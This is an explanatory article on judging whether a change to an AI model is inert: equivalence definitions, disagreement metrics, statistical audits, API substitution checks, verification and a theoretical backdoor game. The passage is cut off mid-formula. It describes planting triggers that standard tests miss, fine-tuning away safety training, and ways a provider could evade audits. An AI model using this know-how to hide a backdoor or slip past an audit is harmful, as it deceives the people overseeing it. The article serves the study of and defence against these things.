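# When a Change to an AI Model Can Be Called Inert: Functional Equivalence Relative to Inputs, Later Training and Threat Model

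## What does it mean to call a change to a model inert?

A change to an AI model is inert if it makes no difference that matters. Developers often train their models further on new data, compress them to run on cheaper hardware, or remove parts. After each change, someone has to decide whether the results of safety tests on the old version still hold for the new one, which depends on whether the change was inert. Whether it was inert depends on which inputs count, what training may still follow, and who might try to exploit the model.

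Suppose a bank fine-tunes its customer-service chatbot by training it further on a small set of new examples. Engineers put 5,000 test questions to both the original model and the changed model, and the two give the same answer to every question. The engineers also find that the models produce different internal values while processing those questions. The bank must decide whether it can ignore these differences or needs to have them explained before it releases the changed model to customers.

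A test can miss an important change to a model. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier trained to read the digits in photographs of house numbers. In one phase of training, a tenth of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and were labelled 9, whatever digit they showed. The network learned to answer 9 on 96% of the images with the diamond. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 85% for the training set and 81% for the test set, so a developer who measured only that accuracy would not have noticed the change. The diamond is a trigger, a rare input on which the changed model behaves differently from the original.

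Equal accuracy is weak evidence of equal behaviour. Two classifiers that are each right 81% of the time can disagree on as many as 38% of images, if they err on different ones. Comparing outputs directly on ordinary images did little better here. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues scored each method of comparison on how sharply it separated versions of the network saved before the trigger training from those saved after it. Comparing outputs scored 0.09 on ordinary images and 0.62 on stamped images, but nobody can run the stamped-image test without already knowing about the diamond.

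### Functions, weights and mechanisms

From the outside, a neural network is a function. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes it as a graph of simple operations that together turn one list of numbers into another. In a classifier the last operation is usually the softmax, which converts raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(s_k)}$$

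Each $p_i$ is greater than zero, and they add up to one. A chatbot likewise takes the conversation so far as its input $x$ and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. We call the original model $f$ and the changed model $g$, so $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are their output probabilities on the same input.

The function contains weights and activations. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes for each input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which usually changes the activations too.

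A model's mechanism is the internal computation that takes it from input to output. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes small networks that learn modular addition, the kind of addition used on a clock face. Early in training, such a network memorises the sums it has seen. Much later, it learns a general procedure that uses trigonometric identities. Both mechanisms give the same answers on the training sums, so only sums left out of training reveal which one the network is using.

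Model diffing means comparing two related models to find what changed. An engineer can do this from the outside by giving both models the same prompts and looking for patterns in how their responses differ. Barez and colleagues describe a version in which a language model extracts and summarises the differences, so the engineer needs no access to the weights. Diffing from the inside usually means breaking the activations down into recurring patterns, or features, and looking for features that only one of the models has. This can raise false alarms because fine-tuning may rotate the direction in which a model encodes an old feature, and Barez and colleagues report that current methods cannot tell a rotated feature from a new one.

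### Three strengths of equivalence

The strictest standard asks for the same output on every possible input. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, states it as

$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole input space. Models with very different weights can meet this standard. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network one can multiply everything that enters a neuron by 10 and everything that leaves it by 0.1, and no output changes. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, has no effect on the output either.

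Large language models have a similar freedom. A theorem about transformers, which *QuaRot* (2024) credits to Ashkboos and colleagues, allows an engineer to rotate the activations that pass between a model's blocks, provided that the weights on either side of each block undo the rotation. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the rotated model gives the same output for any input sequence. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this does not hold for arbitrary rotations in transformers with LayerNorm, a step that subtracts an average. Where the theorem applies, comparing the weights would show changes almost everywhere, even though the model behaves exactly as before. A difference in weights therefore cannot by itself prove that anything of consequence has changed.

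Exact equivalence is rare apart from deliberate rewritings of this kind. Albarghouthi calls it a very strong requirement and thinks that even a milder form, which compares only the top-ranked label, is highly unlikely to hold in practice. Equivalence is also hard to check. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) showed in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no method is likely to be fast on every pair. Their proof builds two networks that differ only on inputs that solve a number puzzle, so finding a difference is as hard as solving the puzzle.

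A weaker standard asks for agreement only within a bounded region $R$ of inputs, and lets the outputs differ slightly:

$$m(f(x), g(x)) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in R.$$

Here $m$ is some measure of the distance between two outputs, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance that still counts as no difference. Albarghouthi justifies the restriction by pointing out that most possible images are meaningless noise, and nobody cares how a network labels them. His practical version requires the two networks to agree on slightly brightened or darkened variants of each image in a finite set of real ones. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, apply the same idea to compressed networks, but find the "for all" still too strict, since a model fails if there is one bad input anywhere in the region. The strict test cannot distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5%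 of inputs from one that deviates on 10%, because both fail. They therefore define a second version, in which a share $\gamma$ of the region must stay within $\varepsilon$. They measure the share by volume, which is equivalent to drawing inputs from the region uniformly at random.

Real inputs do not arrive uniformly. An input distribution $D$ is a rule that says how likely each possible input is, such as the prompts of a test set or the prompts of real users. Equivalence on a distribution, within a tolerance, requires that the expected distance between the two models' outputs be at most $\varepsilon$:

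$$d_D(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, m(f(x), g(x)) \,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The choice of $m$ affects the result. If $m$ is 0 when the models rank the same answer first and 1 otherwise, then it is 0 even when one model is 51% sure of that answer and the other is 99% sure. Total variation distance is a finer measure, equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when no answer has a nonzero probability under both models.

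Because $d_D$ is an average, it can hide rare and large disagreements. With total variation and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the models may disagree completely on one prompt in a thousand. A service that handles a million prompts a day could then have a thousand complete disagreements daily and still meet the standard. A small $d_D$ therefore does not guarantee agreement on every input, although Jagielski and colleagues note that models which agree on every input agree perfectly on every distribution and under every measure of similarity.

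### What a distribution leaves free

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) works out how much more room the weaker standard leaves when changes to the weights are very small. If $\Delta$ is a small change to the weights, the output on input $x$ moves by approximately $J_x \Delta$, where $J_x$ is the table of derivatives that records how strongly each weight affects each output on that input. To this first-order approximation, the change has no effect on the output for any input if $J_x \Delta = 0$ for all $x$.

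Under a distribution the condition is looser. Neyshabur expands the average distance and gets

$$d_D(f_w, f_{w+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} F(w)\, \Delta,$$

where the matrix $F(w)$ averages products of those derivatives over inputs drawn from $D$. A change is invisible on $D$, to this order, if $F(w)\Delta = 0$. Every change that is invisible on all inputs passes this test as well. Others pass it too, because inputs that $D$ never draws contribute nothing to $F(w)$.

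Suppose a neuron stays at zero for every prompt in $D$ and activates only on some string outside $D$. An engineer can change the neuron's outgoing weights in any way without changing $d_D$, but the model's output on that string may change completely.

Neyshabur wanted better training algorithms that ignore weight differences with no effect on the function. He warned that, for this purpose, counting only the invariances that hold on all inputs may give an underestimate. An auditor has reason to worry about the additional invariances, which hold on $D$ but not on all inputs. A change that leaves the model's outputs the same on $D$ but alters them elsewhere can add a trigger that a test on $D$ would miss.

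### When agreement on a distribution is agreement everywhere

Agreement on a distribution can be as strong as agreement on every input. Suppose $D$ gives every possible text some probability, however small, and $\varepsilon$ is zero. The expected distance is a sum of terms $p(x) \cdot m(f(x), g(x))$, one for each text. None of these terms can be negative, so they add up to zero only if each of them is zero. Since no $p(x)$ is zero, the distance must be zero on every text. For inputs that vary continuously, such as idealised images, the argument also needs both networks to be continuous functions. *Marich* (2023), a paper on copying models by querying them, contains a special case of this result, in which the distribution is uniform over all inputs and matching a model on it is equivalent to matching the model everywhere.

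Ordinary language models can produce distributions of this sort. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so a model that writes prompts by sampling from its full output distribution gives every text up to its maximum length some chance of appearing.

The gap between the two standards must therefore have another source, and there are three possibilities. First, the distribution may leave inputs out. The bank's test set, treated as a distribution, gives each of its questions a probability of 1 in 5,000 and every other text a probability of zero. Second, the tolerance may be too generous, because an input with probability $p$ can show a distance as large as $\varepsilon / p$ without breaking the bound. Under total variation, this means that any single input rarer than $\varepsilon$ may get an entirely different answer. Third, testing is finite, so testers observe only an average over the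 prompts that happened to come up, not the expectation itself, and they need statistics to work out how much such a sample can prove.

Testing more prompts from the same $D$ reduces the sampling error but does not address the inputs that $D$ excludes, so each source of error needs its own remedy.

Software engineers face the same difficulty when they ask whether a rewritten program still does what the old one did. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) introduces FEAGENT, a system that uses a language model to gather evidence on that question. It judges equivalence relative to stated inputs, observable behaviours and assumptions about the environment, because finitely many queries cannot establish universal equivalence. It can also return "unclear". That option would suit model audits, where finding no differences on a narrow test set often does not justify a stronger verdict.

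### Further training and adversaries

Even models that give exactly the same output on every input can differ after further training. Suppose a network with two weights computes $w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$. In the original model both weights are 1. In the changed model $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, which by the scaling rule gives the same output for every $x$. Both models are then trained on a single example, with input 1 and target 2, for one step of gradient descent on half the squared error with a step size of 0.01. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other weight. The original model's weights both become 1.01, and its output rises only from 1 to about 1.02. The changed model's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and its output rises to about 2.00, which is the target. Shen cites earlier work on this sensitivity of gradients to rescaling, which led researchers to propose training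 methods that avoid it.

Models usually change after release, because companies update them and anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it. Barez and colleagues observe that a test describes the model as it was on the day it was tested, and that the test provides less assurance as the weights change.

Some people also choose their inputs deliberately. A threat model states who or what might cause harm through a model, and with what access and effort. Jagielski and colleagues, who study model theft, describe attackers by their goals, their knowledge of the task and deployment, and their access to the model. A customer typing into the bank's chat window can try a few hundred odd prompts. Whoever planted a trigger needs only one attempt, even if $D$ gives the trigger a probability of one in a trillion.

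Both considerations fit the notation already in place. Let $T$ be a stated set of further training procedures, and write $f_t$ and $g_t$ for the models that result from applying procedure $t$ to the original and to the changed model. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a stated adversary could find and submit. The change from $f$ to $g$ is inert relative to $D$, $T$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$ if

1. $d_D(f, g) \le \varepsilon$;
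2. $d_D(f_t, g_t) \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$ in $T$;
3. $m(f(x), g(x)) \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $A$.

This three-part notation is a convenience, not an established definition, and a real audit would have to adjust it. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so a fair comparison gives both models the same data in the same order. Even then, $\varepsilon$ should be no smaller than the difference between two training runs that start from the same original model, or even an unchanged model would fail. The third condition uses the worst case instead of the average because an adversary chooses inputs rather than sampling them at random. An adversary who holds the weights can also train the model before choosing the inputs, so the third condition then has to cover $f_t$ and $g_t$ as well.

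The bank's 5,000 matching answers are evidence only for the first condition, and only when $D$ consists of those questions and $m$ compares the wording of the answers. The digit reader with the black diamond may well satisfy the first condition on ordinary photographs, but it fails the third if $A$ contains a stamped photograph.

Calling a change inert does not mean that the model is safe. If the original chatbot gives customers dangerous advice, it will still do so after an inert change. A change that fails the conditions can also be good, since a repair is supposed to alter behaviour. Similarly, *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* notes that a comparison can detect behaviour added by a software patch, but calling the addition an improvement requires knowledge of the program's purpose or human judgement.

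The three conditions compare only outputs, not the mechanisms that produce them, and people disagree about whether that is enough. On the behaviour-only view, an audit should judge a model only by its outputs, so the bank may ignore any internal difference that never changes an answer. Others take a different mechanism behind the same outputs as a warning, because it may produce different outputs on untested inputs. They think the bank should find out what changed before it deploys the model.

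## How is agreement between two models measured, and what does a test prove?

Developers usually check a compressed language model by comparing its benchmark accuracy with the original's, and treat it as a replacement if the scores are close. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, examined this practice for six methods of quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Across seven benchmark tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or the reverse.

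An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original and the changed model both answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions:

| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Original model wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Both models score 80%, but 160 answers have flipped. If the models also chose different wrong options on 40 of the 120 questions both got wrong, they disagree on 200 questions, a fifth of the test. Dutta and colleagues don't count these wrong-to-wrong changes, which would raise their figures for multiple-choice tasks by 20 to 40%.

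According to Dutta and colleagues, the gains and losses cancel because the model's first choice has a smaller probability lead over its second when it is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, that lead averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The higher rate for wrong answers helps offset the fact that a changed right answer always becomes wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right when there are four options.

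Counting disagreements requires both models to answer the same questions. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves that whether one model duplicates others cannot be determined from usage logs of any size if different models received different inputs. The bank therefore has to run the same prompts through both models and cannot compare last month's chats with the original to this month's chats with the changed one.

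### From answers to probabilities

Language models write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so testers can also count disagreements token by token. They feed both models the same text and record, at each position, whether the models rank the same token first. Even a low rate of disagreement per token can change most long answers. If 1% of top choices change independently, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one change, and after the first change the two models are continuing different texts.

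Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that a test that always takes the most likely token checks only the peak of each distribution, whereas users often sample from the whole distribution.

A tester who cares about one kind of behaviour can score it instead. For example, a scoring function might rate the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1, and the tester then compares the distribution of scores from the original model with that from the changed model. Comparing distributions can reveal a few very toxic replies that an average would hide, but it ignores which prompt received which score. If the original model insults half the customers and is polite to the rest, and the changed model does the reverse, the two distributions can be identical.

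The finest of the common measures compares all the output probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's distribution $p$ to the changed model's distribution $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If the original model is 51% sure of a token and the changed model 99% sure, with only one other token possible, the KL divergence is 1.57 (with natural logarithms). Swapping the roles of the models gives 0.62, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to say which model came first.

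KL divergence is hard to translate into a number of changed answers. For small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in probabilities, while the number of changed top choices grows roughly in proportion to the shift. For example, if the original model is split 50–50 between two choices for the next token and the changed model is split 51–49, the total variation distance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.0002. At 60–40, total variation is ten times larger, at 0.1, but KL is about a hundred times larger, at 0.02.

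In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared the share of top tokens that changed with two measures of divergence, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The share was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. It also rose with the square root of KL divergence, but the factor relating the two varied fourfold across models and texts.

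The variation comes mostly from averaging. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text a tenth of the tokens have 0.1 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01. The average square root is 0.1 in the first text but only about 0.03 in the second, so the second text has about a third as many changed choices for the same reported KL. Felicio found this pattern in mathematical word problems, where a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

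Dutta and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.981 between KL and flips on MMLU. The two results are compatible because KL ranks changed models well on a single set of questions and less well across different sets. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models from different settings whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL ranked the pair wrongly in 11% of cases and total variation did so in 1%. Total variation has limits too, since the ratio fell below one for two models in a later test on program code.

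### What a clean test can rule out

Whichever measure the testers choose, they apply it to a limited number of prompts. Suppose the two models disagree on a share $p$ of the input distribution, and the testers draw $n$ prompts from it independently. The chance of seeing no disagreement at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

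The true rate is then at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, meaning that if the rate were higher, a test would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

After 3,000 prompts with no disagreement, the bound is 0.1%. A service that handles a billion queries could therefore answer a million of them differently and still be consistent with the test. Testers would need three million prompts with no disagreement to lower the bound to one in a million. A single disagreement among 3,000 prompts raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

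The bank's 5,000 matching answers give an upper bound of 0.06% on the disagreement rate, but only if the engineers drew the questions at random from what customers ask. If a colleague wrote the questions, the bound applies only to the kind of questions that colleague tends to write. The bound also doesn't identify the inputs on which the models might differ, which could be harmless oddities or a deliberately hidden trigger.

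### A test that can stop at any time

The $3/n$ bound suits models that give one fixed answer per prompt. Most chatbots sample their replies, so even an unchanged model will often give different replies to the same prompt. Testers therefore have to ask whether the changed model's behaviour differs from the original's by more than chance. They may also want to check the model repeatedly as it is updated, but repeating an ordinary statistical test raises the overall risk of a false alarm, because each test can produce one.

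Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that avoids this problem. It treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the two models behave differently. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that their distributions of scores are no further apart than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The test works as follows:

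1. The auditor draws a batch of prompts and gives each one to both models.
2. A scoring function turns each reply into a number from 0 to 1. Call the scores on prompt $i$ $b_i$ for the original model and $b'_i$ for the changed model.
3. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier batches, gives each score a value between $-q$ and $q$, where $q$ is less than ½. Its training rewards high values for scores typical of the original model and low values for scores typical of the changed one.
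4. The auditor computes a betting score for the batch, $S_t = \prod_i \dfrac{1 + \phi(b_i) - \phi(b'_i)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$.
5. The gambler's wealth starts at 1, and the auditor multiplies it by each $S_t$. If it reaches $1/\alpha$, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a change. Otherwise the auditor retrains $\phi$ on all the scores so far and draws another batch.

$\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. At the usual 5%, the gambler has to reach a wealth of 20. Suppose the tolerance is zero, and on some prompt $\phi$ gives 0.2 to the original model's score and −0.2 to the changed model's. Wealth is then multiplied by 1.4, and nine such wins in a row bring it to 20.7. If $\phi$ reverses the two values, wealth is multiplied by 0.6.

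The distance in the null hypothesis is the largest average gap $\mathbb{E}[\phi(b) - \phi(b')]$ that any permitted network could produce. If that distance is at most $\varepsilon$, each prompt multiplies the gambler's wealth by at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^{\varepsilon}$ on average. This factor is never more than 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, so the auditor can check after every batch and stop at any time.

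Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They fine-tuned away the safety training of each and saved ten altered versions, called checkpoints. An automatic service scored the replies for toxicity. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and results for Gemma and Mistral were similar. More heavily altered checkpoints needed fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself under different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

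They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. At a tolerance of about 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only Llama 3's sampling settings, the test detected all five changed models every time. At higher tolerances it detected fewer, as intended. In two cases, 3 of 24 runs wrongly flagged a model, which is above the 5% limit on false alarms, although chance could explain this with so few runs.

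These are good results for broad changes in a behaviour that a program can score. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. A change to one prompt in a thousand produces an average gap of less than 0.001, well within a tolerance of 0.0038.

### Why finding no change does not establish equivalence

For the checkpoints closest to the original Llama 3, about a fifth of test runs failed to detect a change the researchers knew was there. A smaller test would miss such changes more often. If two models disagree on 1% of prompts, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no disagreement. A developer who wants to report "no significant change" can therefore make that result more likely by using fewer prompts.

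Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, describe the remedy, which statisticians first used to check whether cheaper drugs work as well as established ones. An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis. It starts from the assumption that the two distributions differ by at least a margin $\theta$:

$$H_0: d(P, Q) \ge \theta \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: d(P, Q) < \theta.$$

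Only strong evidence of similarity can overturn the assumption that the two models differ, so a small or noisy test makes it harder for the developer to show equivalence. The test controls the risk of declaring two different models equivalent, which is the risk that matters here.

The $3/n$ bound is a simple equivalence test. If the null hypothesis is that the models disagree on at least 0.1% of inputs, 3,000 prompts without a disagreement are enough to reject it at the 5% level, but 300 are not. The test by Richter and colleagues instead has the null hypothesis that the difference is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ therefore makes the test less sensitive, and a run that ends without an alarm does not show that the models are equivalent.

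An equivalence test also works better with very large samples. Almost any change to a model has some effect on its outputs, so a test for exact equality will reject almost every changed model if it uses enough data. An equivalence test accepts differences smaller than the margin.

Someone still has to choose the margin and a method for calculating the threshold for equivalence. Liu and Gandy compare two such methods. In their experiments, the first, which assumes that the estimated distance follows a bell curve, gave too many false findings of equivalence when samples or margins were small. The second, which resamples the data many times, kept these errors under control but was less able to detect real equivalence.

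### Checking which model an API is serving

Many customers can use a model only through an API, which lets them send prompts and receive replies. The provider could replace the model with a cheaper version without telling them. A customer who wants to audit for such a change cannot see the new model's weights, and sometimes cannot see its output probabilities either.

Gao and colleagues compare two samples of replies to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of replies, they count the positions that contain the same token. If both sources are the same model, two replies from different sources should match about as often as two from the same source. They measure any shortfall with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, then check whether it is larger than chance would produce.

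In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantized and watermarked models. It also detected that models had been fine-tuned on program code when it compared their replies about Wikipedia articles, which suggests that fine-tuning seldom affects only its intended subject. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

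Milder substitutions are harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text written by full-precision models from text written by their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance. The test from Gao and colleagues also detected compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time. A dishonest provider can make detection even harder by sending only some queries to the substitute. It can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model, so a customer who tests with them learns nothing about the model that answers ordinary queries.

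Output probabilities give stronger evidence, but Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that some large providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, did not return them. They also discuss using secure hardware to confirm which model is running, but this would need the provider's cooperation.

Later methods get more information from each query. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tests models with ordinary prompts, so a provider cannot easily spot the audit. As *DiFR* (2025) summarises it, the auditor takes one reply from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the API's reply among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *AgentProv* (2026) compares AI agents by the tools they choose. Because the possible choices are finite, its statistic can detect any difference in how often the model picks each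 one, given enough samples.

The strongest reported results come from *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. On 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. By the formula for clean tests, 16 comparisons without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17%, so a customer would want more comparisons before accusing a provider of fraud.

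### Proving equivalence

All of these methods run the models on particular inputs. Formal verification reasons mathematically about a whole set of inputs, which removes the sampling error. What it proves depends on how the engineer specifies that set. The strictest specification covers every possible input, and two different networks rarely meet it. An engineer doesn't need a proof for a finite set, because they can run both networks on each input.

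Albarghouthi's practical version covers the neighbourhoods of a finite set of images. It requires more than agreement between the two networks because they can receive different variants of the same image. Even identical networks fail if a slight change in brightness alters their label. To isolate the effect of a change to the model, an engineer would give both networks the same variant.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses a tool called VeryDiff to calculate limits on the difference between two networks layer by layer. For example, let $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 1.01x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Bounding each function separately shows only that $f$ lies between −1 and 1 and $g$ between −1.01 and 1.01, which would allow them to differ by 2.01. Tracking the difference directly gives $0.01x$, which is never larger than 0.01 in absolute value.

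VeryDiff proved that networks for avoiding aircraft collisions were equivalent within a tolerance in 150 cases, compared with 121 for a leading general-purpose verifier. Proving that two classifiers always choose the same label was much harder. Teuber and colleagues say that such agreement is typically impossible over large regions of inputs, because removing parts of a network inevitably changes some labels. They propose requiring agreement only where the original network is confident, such as where it gives its top label a probability of at least 90%. This weaker property can hold over much larger regions, but it doesn't cover inputs on which the original was unsure.

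Size is the main obstacle. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) attribute the practical limit to memory, since standard tools must fit the weights and the matrices for the bounds on a single graphics processor. Splitting the weights between two processors reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without loosening the bounds.

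The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), indicate the current scale of neural network verification. The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million, but its benchmark concerns the behaviour of one network rather than agreement between two. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Richter and colleagues tested is almost 60 times as large as that classifier.

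Two networks with a proof of equivalence could still occasionally disagree when they run on real hardware. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Rounding can change the answer on inputs very close to the boundary between two labels.

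## What can differ on the inputs a test almost never draws?

After the bank's clean test of 5,000 questions, the original and the changed chatbot could still disagree on up to 0.06% of inputs. If whoever changed the model chose those inputs deliberately, the bank would want to recognise them when they arrive. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is possible, using a game between an attacker, who changes a model, and a defender, who has to notice when someone exploits the change.

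### The backdoor game

A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a trigger and almost the same everywhere else. In the game, every model is a function that answers 0 or 1. Both the original function and the changed one must belong to a fixed class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$.
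2. A referee draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from $D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a changed function $g$. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall:

$$g(x^*) \ne f(x^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[g(x) \ne f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives $f$ and a fresh random input from $D$. On tails, the defender receives $g$ and the trigger.
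5. The defender says whether the coin came up heads or tails.

If the attacker breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins on tails whatever they answer. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on as many random inputs from $D$ as they like, but doesn't get the original for comparison. A bank that kept its original chatbot could do better by running both models on every incoming question and comparing the answers. This would double its computing costs and also flag every answer that the bank meant to change.

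The defender also gets a particular input to judge. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because earlier work showed that an attacker can make a backdoor undetectable to anyone who must judge the model without seeing an input. Judging inputs as they arrive is enough if the attacker has only one chance to change the model and the defender can block suspicious inputs afterwards.

The work restricts a model to two possible answers, but a chatbot writes text. The four researchers did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose less technical account, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring bits that don't matter, such as differences in phrasing. ARC doesn't think the restriction affects the conclusions much.

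### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with indicator functions. Suppose the inputs are the 1,048,576 strings of 20 zeros and ones, all equally likely under $D$. For each string $a$, the class contains the indicator function $\mathbb{1}_a$, which outputs 1 on $a$ and 0 on every other string.

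An attacker who controls the trigger can pick two strings $a$ and $b$ at random, make $\mathbb{1}_a$ (which outputs 1 on $a$ and 0 on every other string) the original function and $\mathbb{1}_b$ the changed one, and use $a$ as the trigger. The functions disagree only on $a$ and $b$, or about two inputs in a million. If a coin lands heads, the defender receives $\mathbb{1}_a$ and a random string, and if it lands tails, they receive $\mathbb{1}_b$ and $a$. In both cases they see a function that singles out one random string, together with an unrelated random string, so they can only guess whether the function was changed.

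In Christiano and colleagues' own example, the attacker sees a random trigger before choosing the original function, and the result is the same. The attacker has removed an oddity from the original instead of adding one, and the changed function looks as normal as any other.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to $\mathbb{1}_a$ before the referee draws the trigger. The trigger is almost certainly some other string, on which $\mathbb{1}_a$ outputs 0. The changed function must output 1 there, and the only function in the class that does is $\mathbb{1}_{x^*}$. The defender can therefore say "tails" whenever the function outputs 1 on the input they received. An original function outputs 1 on only one random input in 1,048,576, so the defender almost always wins.

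The random draw helps the defender, since actual attackers usually pick their own triggers, but letting the attacker choose the input distribution helps the attacker. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which studies related attacks and defences, reverses both choices by fixing the distribution and letting the attacker choose specific inputs, so neither setting is simply harder than the other.

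### How rare the disagreement has to be

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer 1 to every number above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. Moving the cutoff can give a single number either label, but no cutoff gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Rules that answer 1 inside an interval have a VC dimension of 2. The indicator functions have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them answers 1 on two different strings. For neural networks, according to ARC, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

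Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any method can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

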